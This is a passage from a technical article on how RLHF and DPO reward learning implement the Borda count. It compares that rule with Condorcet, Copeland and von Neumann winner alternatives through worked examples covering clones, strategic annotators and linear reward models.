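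Because reward learning follows the Borda count, annotators can manipulate it as voters can. In the 60–40 example, the 60% group prefers A, but B has the highest score. If those annotators pretend to prefer C to B, the share choosing B over C drops from 1.0 to 0.4. The scores become 0.60 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.50 for C, and the reward model ranks A first.

### Direct preference optimization

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO still follows the Borda count, because the language model's probabilities take the place of the rewards.

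The derivation starts from the last step of RLHF, which maximizes average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference policy. The policy that does this best is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The constant β log Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards. Every policy therefore corresponds to a set of rewards equal to β times the logarithm of its trained-to-reference ratio. DPO substitutes these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of the recorded labels.

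DPO solves the same fitting problem, written in terms of probabilities. Shirali and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a policy free to take any form, the ratios π(y)/π_ref(y) put responses in the same order as their Borda scores. The ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability, so the most probable response need not be the Borda winner. In the 60–40 example, suppose β is 1 and the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. The fitted rewards then produce a policy with probabilities of about 65%, 29% and 6%. B, the Borda winner, has the highest ratio, at 1.46, compared with 1.08 for A and 0.31 for C, but the model produces A more than twice as often as B.

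A related method, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the Borda score directly rather than through Bradley–Terry. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that RLHF, DPO and IPO are therefore equivalent when nothing keeps the policy near its reference. All three then choose the response with the highest Borda score, a rule that *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* calls the maximal Borda rule. That response is B in both the 60–40 example and the cycle example.

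## Where the Borda count and majority rule disagree

In the 60–40 example, the Borda count chooses B although 60% of annotators rank A first. That majority makes A the Condorcet winner, so the Borda count fails both the Condorcet criterion and the weaker majority criterion. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* uses the same preferences, with five people choosing among colors, to argue that a language model should return the majority's favorite when there is one.

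Longer lists allow larger majorities to lose. Suppose there are m responses, a share p of annotators rank A first and B second, and everyone else ranks B first and A last. A averages p(m − 1) points and B averages p(m − 2) + (1 − p)(m − 1), so B wins whenever

p < (m − 1)/m

With three responses, B can get a higher Borda score than A even when almost two-thirds of annotators rank A first. With ten responses, B can do so even when almost 90% rank A first. This is the worst case for A, because no rival could do better against it than B does here.

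Such reversals are uncommon in simulated elections. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, drew each voter's ranking at random from all possible rankings. When there was a Condorcet winner, the Borda count chose it 95.5% of the time, compared with 80.2% for plurality, which counts only first places. These figures include elections with one or two candidates, where the Borda count can't disagree with the majority. If those made up about two-fifths of the sample, the Borda count's rate with three to five candidates was about 92%. Preferences over a language model's responses aren't random in this way, so the rate in training could be higher or lower.

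The usual argument for B is that it is more broadly acceptable. Every annotator ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. A developer who wants to avoid answers that many users dislike might reasonably prefer B, although rankings alone don't show how much anyone gains or loses.

The Borda count also never chooses a Condorcet loser. The two shares for each pair add up to 1, so the average Borda score across all responses is one half. A Condorcet loser gets less than half the votes against every other response, so its score is below average and some other response must score higher. The argument still works when some responses are compared more often than others. Plurality can choose a Condorcet loser. If 40% of annotators rank A, B, C; 35% rank B, C, A; and 25% rank C, B, A, then A wins with the most first places but loses to both B and C by 60 to 40.

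### Combining groups of annotators

Suppose a rule chooses response B for each of two groups of annotators who compare the same responses. It would be odd if the rule chose something else for the two groups together. A rule that always avoids this is called consistent, and consistency is the central condition in H. Peyton Young's 1974 proof that only the Borda count meets a certain set of conditions. The Borda count is consistent because a response's combined score is the average of its scores in the two groups, weighted by group size.

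A rule that returns a single winner can't satisfy both consistency and the Condorcet criterion. In the cycle example, the criterion permits any choice. Suppose a rule chooses B. Now add a second group of the same size, in which 55% rank B, A, C and 45% rank A, B, C. B is that group's Condorcet winner, so the rule must choose B there too. Consistency then requires B for the combined data, but A beats B by 52.5% to 47.5% and C by 65% to 35%, so the Condorcet criterion requires A. A similar second group causes the same problem for a rule that chooses A or C from the cycle.

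Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, calls consistency a very strong condition. Young showed in 1975 that the only consistent rules that treat all voters equally and all candidates equally are those that award points by place. The Borda count is the only one of these that developers can compute from pairwise shares. Someone who rejects the Borda count for ignoring a majority must therefore give up something else, such as consistency or the requirement of a single winner.

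### Adding a worse response

Without C, A wins the 60–40 example with a score of 0.6 to B's 0.4. Adding C raises B's score to 0.7 and leaves A's at 0.6, so B wins even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B gains because every annotator prefers B to C, while only 60% prefer A to C.

The Borda winner depends on where people rank C as well as on whether C is included. If the 40% group moved C to the bottom and ranked B, A, C, then A's score would rise to 0.8 and A would win, again without any change in anyone's preference between A and B.

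The Borda count therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a condition proposed by the economist Kenneth Arrow. IIA requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. In RLHF, this means the choice between two good responses can depend on the bad ones in the dataset. B wins only if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws, so filtering out poor responses before collecting comparisons could change the winner from B to A.

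Other rules have similar problems. Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, a rule that always returns a ranking and always follows unanimous preferences must either violate IIA or let one person dictate the result. Majority voting on each pair satisfies IIA, but it doesn't always return a ranking because majorities can cycle. In the cycle example, any choice is open to the objection that another option would beat it if the third were absent. A would beat B without C, C would beat A without B, and B would beat C without A. But the 60–40 example has no cycle, and a Condorcet consistent rule chooses A there with or without C.

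Hornischer and Terzopoulou also measured how often different rules satisfy a version of IIA. They rearranged voters' rankings without changing anyone's order between a winner and a loser, then checked whether the loser still lost. The Borda count passed in 37.2% of elections and plurality in 28.5%. Rules that follow majorities did not always do better than the Borda count. The Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many majority contests they win, passed in 28.0%, and Stable Voting, a newer Condorcet consistent rule, passed in 43.0%.

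### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin argues that IIA is stricter than it needs to be to prevent spoilers, which is its main purpose. A spoiler is a candidate who changes the result by splitting another candidate's support. In his example, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because the 25% who vote for Rubio would otherwise vote for Kasich. In the 60–40 example, C doesn't split anyone's support, because no voter ranks C first.

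Maskin proposes that a third option's rank can instead be evidence of how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose an observer knows an annotator's ranking but not how much the annotator benefits from each response, and has no prior reason to expect one response to be better than another. For any three levels of benefit, B and A have the highest and lowest if C is ranked between them, but the highest and middle, which are closer together, if C is ranked below both. On average, the gap between B and A is therefore larger when C is between them. If the benefits are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the average gap is 0.5 with C in between and 0.25 otherwise.

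Maskin therefore proposes a modified version of IIA. The collective ranking of two options must stay the same if every voter keeps them in the same order and keeps the same number of options between them. When the 40% group moves C from between B and A to the bottom, the number of options between B and A falls from one to zero, so the result may change. Maskin defines a spoiler as an option that reverses the collective order of two others by moving from last place to first on some ballots. The modified condition still rules out spoilers of this kind, because such a move doesn't change how many options lie between the other two. Critics can reply that this definition is too narrow, since adding C still makes A lose.

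Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified IIA and several milder conditions. The milder conditions require a rule to return a ranking for every set of preferences, treat voters alike and candidates alike, and respond positively when a candidate rises on a ballot. The rule must also meet a weak form of Young's consistency, and small changes in vote shares must not abruptly reverse a strict ranking. Almost every standard rule meets the milder conditions, so modified IIA is what distinguishes the Borda count.

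The proof assumes a continuum of voters, so that the share holding each ranking can take any value. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite electorates by requiring that the rule not be overly sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences. When fewer supporting conditions are imposed, the result depends on the number of candidates. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy the modified condition and other sensible criteria but are far from the Borda count. For more than three candidates and finitely many voters, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that only the Borda count satisfies the modified condition, treats voters equally and respects unanimous preferences.

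This defense is weaker for language models than for elections. Maskin's theorem requires that all responses be treated alike, but Borda scores don't do this if some responses come up in comparisons more often than others. His argument about strength of preference also assumes that C is no more likely to resemble B than to resemble A. But C could be B with a typo, which would explain why every annotator ranks it immediately below B. The fact that the 40% group ranks C between B and A would then not be evidence that they strongly prefer B to A, yet adding C would still make B win.

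### Near-copies

Exact copies can also change the winner. Suppose developers add three copies of B to the 60–40 example, and annotators split evenly between any two copies. A still gets 60% of the votes against every other response, so its score stays at 0.60. Each copy of B gets 40% against A, 100% against C and 50% against each of the three other copies, so its score is

(0.4 + 1.0 + 3 × 0.5)/5 = 0.58

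A now wins, although the copies add no new content. They reduce C to one response in six, below the one-fifth share that B needs to win. Adding three copies of A instead would also make A win, while adding three copies of C would increase B's lead.

| Added to the 60–40 example | A's score | B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| Three copies of A | 0.54 | 0.52 | A |
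| Three copies of B | 0.60 | 0.58 | A |
| Three copies of C | 0.60 | 0.88 | B |

Social choice theorists call a copy of a candidate a clone, and a rule is independent of clones if adding them doesn't change the result. Nicolaus Tideman introduced this requirement in 1987. The Borda count fails it, while the von Neumann winner meets it.

Clones are a practical concern because developers usually sample the responses to a prompt from one or a few language models. A model can express the same content in many ways, such as by swapping an adjective for a synonym, so repeated sampling tends to produce many versions of its common answers and few of its rare ones. Procaccia and colleagues point out that prompts can be unbalanced too, since some companies let annotators talk to the model about whatever they like. They don't estimate how often clones affect reward models in practice.

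Since most near-copies aren't exact, Procaccia and colleagues define a requirement that also covers approximate clones. They represent each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every list of responses and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of one already on the list has two results:

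- No existing response's reward changes by more than δ.
- The new response's reward is within δ of the reward of the response it resembles.

The definition assumes that the recorded vote shares match those in the population, so changes due to sampling error don't count against a method. It is stricter than requiring the winner to stay the same because it applies to every response's reward. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward learning doesn't meet the definition. In the example above, it fails because adding copies at distance zero from B reverses the order of A and B.

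### Weighting responses by similarity

Their solution is to give near-copies less influence. Each response y gets a weight w(y), the share of all possible responses that are closer to y than to any other response on the list, with ties split evenly. The weighted loss is

L_w(r) = − sum over y and z of w(y) w(z) P(y beats z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) × sum over y of w(y) r(y)²

where λ controls the penalty that keeps the rewards finite. Apart from the penalty, this is the ordinary reward-learning loss with the weights w in place of the comparison distribution D. The fitted rewards therefore follow a Borda score in which wins against unusual responses count for more than wins against near-copies.

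If A, B and C each start with a weight of one-third, four identical copies of B share B's third and get one-twelfth each. C's weight doesn't change, so B wins however many copies the list contains. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones, provided annotators' rewards are limited in how quickly they can change with distance.

Near-copies needn't have equal weights. In one of the paper's examples, three responses are at corners of a square, and one has a weight of 0.375. When a fourth response is added close to it, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the new response gets 0.395. The other two weights fall only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24.

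They also tested the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator, who attached different importance to food, art and romance. With the original dataset, the standard method gave answers about romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-copies, answers about art did best. The weighted method's average rewards stayed roughly the same. Near-copies can therefore change which answers a reward model scores highest, but this test used only one prompt and simulated annotators.

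The weights also depend on how developers represent text as points, how they measure distance and which points they count as possible responses. The votes don't determine these choices. In the Paris experiment, the researchers used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, and treated a high-dimensional cube as the space of possible responses. Other choices of space gave similar results there. However, an embedding may place two answers close together even when annotators judge them very differently, for example because only one contains the word "not".

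With this method, the result still depends on irrelevant alternatives. In the 60–40 example, B wins if C's weight is more than one-fifth, and A wins if it is less. C's weight depends on how different it is from A and B, so the developer's measure of similarity can determine whether A or B wins.

### Misreporting preferences

The 60% group can make A win if enough of its members falsely claim to prefer C to B. A and B tie if a third of the group, or 20% of all annotators, does this, and A wins if any more do.

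If too many of them do this, the plan can backfire. Suppose the whole 60% group claims to prefer C to B. The 40% group, which ranks A last, can respond by making the same claim. C's score then rises to 0.70 and C wins, although every annotator prefers B to C. C is also the Condorcet loser under their true preferences, so the guarantee that the Borda count never chooses a Condorcet loser applies only to reported preferences. The 60% group can avoid this by having only some of its members misreport. If those members make up between 20% and 40% of all annotators, A wins whatever the 40% group does.

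Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives annotators an incentive to misreport. They base this on earlier work on the Borda count, citing a 1998 paper by the philosopher Michael Dummett. They don't prove a separate theorem about annotators' incentives or test whether annotators act on them.

The Borda count isn't the only rule that can reward misreporting. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule returns a single winner and at least three candidates can win, it either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards misreporting. Maskin argues that averaging people's ratings would make the problem worse, because voters could then gain by exaggerating even when there are only two options. With two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, so voters can't gain by lying.

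Still, some rules are easier to manipulate than others. In the 60–40 example, a Condorcet consistent rule gives neither group a reason to lie, since the majority already gets its favorite and the minority can't stop A from winning. Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe an experiment by Holliday and colleagues in which neural networks learned to manipulate every voting rule tested, even when they knew only which candidate won each majority contest. The Borda count and plurality seemed easier to manipulate than Split Cycle, a Condorcet consistent rule that discards the narrowest majority in each cycle.

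Stanford's chapter notes that annotators may label strategically if they believe it will benefit them. How much this matters for RLHF depends on what they know and want. A paid annotator who sees a few pairs, doesn't know which other responses are in the dataset and won't use the finished model has little reason to label strategically. An organized group of users rating a public chatbot might have both a reason and enough votes to change the result.

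## How real labels and reward models change the rule

The Borda theorem assumes independently drawn pairs, unlimited labels and a model that can give each response any reward. When one of these conditions fails, the winner can change even though every annotator's preferences stay the same.

### Which pairs annotators compare

In the 60–40 example, let a, b and c be the shares of A, B and C among the sampled responses, so that a + b + c = 1. If a response compared with itself counts as half a win,

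Borda(A) = 0.5a + 0.6b + 0.6c

Borda(B) = 0.4a + 0.5b + 1.0c

Subtracting the first from the second gives −0.1(a + b) + 0.4c, which equals 0.5c − 0.1 because a + b = 1 − c. B therefore leads when C makes up more than a fifth of the sample, and A leads when C makes up less, however the rest is split between A and B.

Training itself can push C's share below a fifth, because developers usually sample responses from a recent version of the model. Suppose the first version produces A, B and C equally often. The fitted rewards for A, B and C are then 0, 0.31 and −1.24, so B ranks first. If β is 1, the model trained on these rewards produces A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%. If the next comparisons use responses sampled from that model, A's Borda score is 0.56 and B's is 0.52, so the next reward model ranks A first.

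Developers may also choose pairs deliberately, for instance by comparing the most promising responses with each other more often. The fitted model still matches each response's total wins, but responses now face different mixes of opponents, so their win rates no longer determine their order. In the 60–40 example, suppose annotators compare A with B k times as often as they compare either one with C. If the model scores A and B equally, it predicts an even split between them and the same share q for each against C. Matching their total wins then requires 0.6k + 0.6 = 0.5k + q for A and 0.4k + 1 = 0.5k + q for B, which both hold only when k = 2 and q = 0.8. A ranks first if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either with C.

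### Majority-voted labels and the Copeland rule

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this, treating the minority's votes as noise. This changes every entry of the preference matrix above one half to 1 and every entry below one half to 0. The proof of the Borda theorem still applies to the new matrix, but a response's score is now the share of other responses it beats. Ranking responses by this score is the Copeland rule.

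The Copeland rule ranks A first in the 60–40 example because A beats two responses, B beats one and C beats none. The rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, however often each response appears in the sample, because a Condorcet winner beats every other response.

One drawback is that the size of each majority no longer counts. In the cycle example, each response beats one other, so all three get the same reward, and training on equal rewards leaves the policy unchanged. Near-copies can also still change the result. If developers add a copy of B to the cycle example and count the tie between the copies as half a win each, A has two wins, each copy of B has 1.5 and C has one. A now ranks first because it beats both copies of B.

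If each pair of outputs is labeled by majority vote, a Condorcet winner wins all its comparisons, so its best-fitting reward is finite only if developers penalize large rewards. With that penalty, the fitted rewards rank outputs by how many comparisons they win.

### One label per pair

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the Copeland rule to explain why RLHF works well in practice although it fails the Condorcet criterion. The paper assumes that developers collect one label for every pair of responses to a prompt. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. Because each pair has only one label, the recorded share of labels favoring a response is 0 or 1, as with majority labels, so the fitted rewards follow the Copeland rule. Under this assumption, the paper proves that reward learning is Condorcet consistent and satisfies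 pairwise majority consistency.

They base the assumption on cost, since a second label for every pair would double the annotation bill. They also cite OpenAI's 2022 description of its training procedure, in which a labeler received four to nine responses to rank. Nine responses yield 36 pairs, but if one person ranks them all, the labels can't conflict, and the "Condorcet winner" is that person's favorite.

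The proof defines P(y beats z) as the share of collected labels that favor y, so if a pair has only one label, that label counts as a majority. By chance, it may disagree with the population's majority. In the 60–40 example, a random annotator prefers A to B with probability 0.6, A to C with probability 0.6, and always prefers B to C. If a different annotator labels each pair, A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4.

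| Labels in the 60–40 example | A beats both others | B beats both others | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator labels all three pairs | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A different annotator labels each pair | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| Majority of 3 separate annotators per pair | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Majority of 101 separate annotators per pair | 96% | 2% | 2% |

When a different annotator labels each pair, with only one label per pair, B is more likely to win than A, even though A is the population's Condorcet winner. A single label reliably reflects the majority preference only when nearly everyone agrees.

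A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If a thousand similar prompts each have the preferences of the 60–40 example and one label per pair, A will be preferred to B on about 600 of them and B to A on about 400. A model that treats these prompts alike therefore fits the original 60–40 matrix and ranks B first, as the Borda count does. It would follow the Copeland rule only if it memorized the labels for each prompt. The result of Xiao and colleagues describes how closely a model can fit its training labels, so the Borda theorem is the better guide to what the model learns about the population.

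Xiao and colleagues themselves call RLHF's consistency in practice "largely incidental", a by-product of limited budgets. For developers who can afford several labels per pair, they propose minimizing

L(r) = − sum over y and z of 1[P(y beats z) > ½] log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where 1[...] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is reward learning on majority labels. If annotators supply complete rankings, it meets the Condorcet criterion, the majority criterion and pairwise majority consistency, and it never ranks a response below one that everybody likes less. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it needs far more labelers and data. Their case for it rests on proofs, so whether it would produce better language models is an open question.

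### Linear reward models

A real reward model can't set each response's reward separately, because one set of parameters scores them all. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* analyzes the simplest case. As in Dai and Fleisig's version of the Condorcet criterion, each response has numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(y) = θ₁x₁(y) + θ₂x₂(y) + … + θ_d x_d(y)

where x₁(y) to x_d(y) are the features and θ₁ to θ_d are the weights. Training adjusts only the weights. Developers get such a model if they freeze a language model and train a new final layer on top of it, though they often train the rest of the model too. The paper assumes that annotators also judge responses by weighted sums, each with their own weights, and it calls the study of this setting linear social choice.

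A linear reward model scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, so it can't produce every ranking. Suppose a compromise response has features that are the average of three others', and three equal groups of annotators each rank a different one of the three first and the compromise second. The compromise beats each of the three by two-thirds to one-third, which makes it both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. But its reward is the average of the other three rewards, so the model can't score it above all three.

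### Ranking a response below one that everyone likes less

Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, requires a rule to rank y above z if every annotator prefers y to z. The Borda count satisfies it, because y then gets at least as many votes as z against any third response and also beats z. Reward learning satisfies it too when each response's reward can be set independently.

Linear reward models can violate unanimity. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* considers methods that choose the weights to minimize a total loss. Each annotator who prefers y to z adds ℓ(r(z) − r(y)) to the loss, for some function ℓ. The paper proves that if ℓ falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing, then there are responses and annotators for which the fitted model violates unanimity, even if every annotator compares every pair. The Bradley–Terry loss and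 the hinge loss, both common in machine learning, meet these conditions.

The construction starts with three responses, U, V and W, which have two features each. In a version with convenient numbers, 60% of annotators give both features a weight of 1, so they rank U, V, W. The other 40% give the first feature a weight of −1 and ignore the second, so they rank W, V, U. Each of the three pairs splits 60–40, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are evenly spaced, about 0.27 apart. The first feature has values 2, 1 and 0, so a weight of about 0.27 on it and zero on the second feature produces rewards with this spacing.

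The next step adds a near-copy of each response. The first feature of U′ and V′ is 0.01 lower than in the originals, and W′ has features (−0.01, 0.02). Each original pair now has four near-identical versions, so the best weights barely change and are now about 0.26 and 0.02.

| Response | Features | Reward to the 60% group | Reward to the 40% group | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
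| V | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| W | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Every annotator prefers W′ to W, but the fitted model ranks W higher. It would rank W′ higher only if its second weight were more than half its first, which would worsen the fit on the pairs that differ more. The fitted model also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the 60% group's ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and a linear model could reproduce it by using that group's weights.

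Majority labels solve only part of the problem. With the modified loss that Xiao and colleagues propose, a linear model returns the majority-consistent ranking whenever some set of weights can produce it. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that no linear rule based only on which side wins each majority vote can always respect unanimity. In some cases a majority-consistent ranking exists but no weights produce it, so any linear model must go against the majority on some pair. The rule's output is the same whether that majority was 51% or 100%, and for some set of annotators with the same majority winners, the vote on that pair is unanimous. The unanimity guarantee of Xiao and colleagues therefore depends on being able to set each output's reward independently.

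### A replacement rule

The paper's alternative is leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It builds a ranking from the top down:

1. Discard every ranking that places a response below one that all annotators like less, and every ranking that no set of weights can produce.
2. Among the responses that can still come first, choose the one with the most majority wins.
3. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue to the end of the list.

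At least one ranking always passes the first step, because every annotator's own ranking does. In the example above, the rule returns the 60% group's ranking, with W′ above W.

The rule satisfies unanimity and the majority criterion. It also satisfies pairwise majority consistency if some weights produce the majority-consistent ranking, and winner monotonicity, meaning that a winning response still wins if an annotator moves it up. The majority criterion can always be met because the annotators who rank a response first have weights that rank it first, but the compromise response shows that the Condorcet criterion can't always be met.

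Developers would need only the winner of each majority vote and the list of unanimous pairs, and they could estimate both from a sample of annotators. The number of calculations grows with the square of the number of responses. Each calculation checks whether any weights satisfy a list of comparisons, which is a standard linear programming problem.

However, the rule violates separability, a version of Young's consistency for whole rankings. It also doesn't settle how to rank new responses, since many sets of weights can produce the same ranking of the listed responses but rank new ones differently. The paper presents the rule as a theoretical benchmark and doesn't claim that it outperforms existing methods.

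### Richer models and more even data

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that a more flexible reward model doesn't by itself guarantee unanimity. The paper treats written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Unanimous agreement is more common among a few principles than among hundreds of annotators. If the reward model violates unanimity, a response that is both more helpful and less harmful than another could get the lower reward.

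They explain the failure as a trade-off between pairs when the weights must stay small. When voters disagree, large differences in reward increase the loss in either direction, so minimizing the loss keeps the weights small. The fit then favors pairs that are common or whose features are far apart. In the example above, U and W are 100 times as far apart as W and W′, so the unanimous vote for W′ has little influence. An explicit limit on the size of the weights can cause the same failure with only one voter.

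Hollender and Kraiczy then allow the reward to be a polynomial in the features. For any fixed degree n, they construct a list of n(n + 1) + 2 responses (eight for degree 2) on which the fitted polynomial violates unanimity. They place the responses so that only one polynomial of that degree gives every response except the last its ideal reward. The last response is a near-copy of another, and this polynomial ranks the two in the wrong order. A similar construction works for neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two.

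The list of responses grows with the model in both constructions. For a fixed list, a sufficiently flexible model can give each response its own reward, and the violation of unanimity disappears. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee of unanimity for all datasets, but they don't show that large reward models often violate it.

Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that, under further assumptions, linear reward learning respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction of feature space and all have the same length. With the Bradley–Terry loss, this symmetry gives every direction equal influence, so the fitted weights are proportional to the average of the voters' weights, after scaling each voter's weights to the same length. If every voter's weights give y a higher weighted sum than z, the average weights do too, even if annotators never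 compared y and z.

With such data, the fitted weights in the example would be proportional to about (0.02, 0.42), and W′ would rank above W. But pairwise majority consistency can still fail. If one response is 1 higher than another on the first feature and 0.5 lower on the second, the 60% group prefers it, while the averaged weights favor the other response. The condition is also far from normal practice, since responses sampled from a language model tend to cluster around a few common answers.

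### Which responses a model can distinguish

The features also limit which responses can receive different rewards. If B and C had identical features in the 60–40 example, they would have to receive the same reward, and the best fit would put A 0.41 above both. A, the Condorcet winner, would then rank first instead of the Borda winner, but the fit would be worse.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's error into two parts. The error is how much the model's loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor of the share of annotators who prefer one response to another. The embedding loss comes from features that fail to distinguish responses. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score per response can reproduce, given the distinctions the features allow.

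They illustrate the division with three responses in a majority cycle, where two-thirds of annotators agree on each pair. If the features don't distinguish the first response from the third, the model must predict an even split between them, although two-thirds of annotators prefer the third. Features that separate all three responses remove the embedding loss but expose the whole cycle, which no set of rewards can fit. The best possible model in this example has an error of about 0.057 per pair either way, so better features only move the error from the embedding loss to the part caused by the cycle.

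The agreement cost can be positive even without a cycle. In the 60–40 example, A is a Condorcet winner, but the best fit has a loss of 1.68 over the three pairs, while a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.35, so the agreement cost is 0.33.

Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds for both parts. As the features become more detailed, the bound on the embedding loss can only fall, and under a mild condition the bound on the agreement cost can only rise. They tested this on synthetic data and on three sets of real preferences: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of sushi) and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbots' answers). With more features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

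Voting theory alone can't explain that intermediate optimum. If the more detailed features include all the information in the simpler ones, adding them never increases the best achievable loss, because a model need not use the extra detail. If total error rises, it must have another cause, such as too little data or limits on how training sets the scores.

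## The von Neumann winner

In the cycle example, every response loses a majority vote to one of the others, but a mixture of the three can avoid losing. Suppose a language model answers the prompt with A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. When annotators compare its answers with any one of the three responses, they prefer the model's answer half the time on average. A von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over responses whose samples annotators prefer at least half the time, on average, against every response.

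Write w(y) for the probability that the distribution gives to response y. Then w is a von Neumann winner if

sum over y of w(y) M(y,z) ≥ 0 for every response z

The left side is the expected margin of w against z, which is the majority margin over z of a response drawn from w, averaged over many draws. An expected margin of zero means that w gets half the votes.

A von Neumann winner doesn't lose to any other distribution either. The expected margin against a mixture is the average of the expected margins against the responses in it, and none of these is negative.

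### The game behind the definition

The definition comes from a two-player game. Each player secretly picks a response to the same prompt, annotators vote between the two, and the first player gains the majority margin from the second. If the first player picks A and the second picks B in the cycle example, the first gains 0.2 and the second loses 0.2. The game is zero-sum, because one player gains what the other loses, and symmetric, because swapping the two picks only flips the sign of the payoff. Rock-paper-scissors is the same kind of game, and a player who always makes the same choice in it is easy to beat, so choosing at random is better.

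Suppose the players choose distributions w and u. The first player's average gain is

G(w,u) = sum over y and z of w(y) u(z) M(y,z)

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every zero-sum game with a finite number of options,

max over w of min over u of G(w,u) = min over u of max over w of G(w,u)

The left side is the largest average gain that the first player can guarantee. The right side is the smallest average gain that the second player can hold the first to. Their common value v is the value of the game.

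In a symmetric game, v is zero. The second player can copy any distribution the first might use, so both can guarantee the same amount. The first can guarantee v and the second −v, so v = −v. Some distribution w therefore guarantees the first player at least zero against every response. This makes w a von Neumann winner, so every preference matrix has one. The proof doesn't assume that Bradley–Terry holds or that majorities don't cycle, and it works even if individual annotators are inconsistent.

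To find a von Neumann winner, developers can solve a linear program. They choose the probabilities w(y) and a number v to

maximize v

subject to sum over y of w(y) M(y,z) ≥ v for every z, with every w(y) ≥ 0 and all of them adding up to 1

The largest possible v is always zero, and any w that reaches it is a von Neumann winner. The program has one main constraint for each response, so standard software solves it quickly for any list that annotators could realistically compare. A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so training methods have to approach the solution in other ways.

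The von Neumann winner is unique when an odd number of annotators each rank all the responses. Ties can produce several winners. For example, if annotators split evenly between two responses, every mixture of the two qualifies.

### Solving the two examples

If there is a Condorcet winner y, the only von Neumann winner is the distribution that always produces y. This distribution is a von Neumann winner because y beats every other response. Any distribution w that gives some probability to other responses is not a von Neumann winner, because those responses lose to y and y only ties with itself, so w's expected margin against y is negative.

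In the 60–40 example, A therefore gets a probability of 1, whereas the Borda count chooses B.

In the cycle example, the margins are M(A,B) = 0.2, M(B,C) = 0.4 and M(C,A) = 0.4. All three responses need some probability. For example, a distribution that used only A and B would lose to A. The expected margin of w against each response must also be zero, because the expected margin of w against itself is zero, and that margin is an average of the expected margins against A, B and C, none of which can be negative.

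The expected margin against A is zero when 0.4 × w(C) = 0.2 × w(B), so B is twice as likely as C. The expected margin against B is zero when 0.2 × w(A) = 0.4 × w(C), so A is also twice as likely as C. The probabilities are therefore 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. Each row below adds up the contributions to the expected margin against one opponent.

| Opponent | From A | From B | From C | Total |
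|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0 | 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08 | 0 |
| **C** | 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.16 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

In any cycle of three responses, the von Neumann winner gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the lowest probability because A's margin over B is the smallest.

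The von Neumann winner gives A the same probability as B, even though A has the lowest Borda score of the three, at 0.45, and B has the highest. A gets its probability because it is the only response that beats B.

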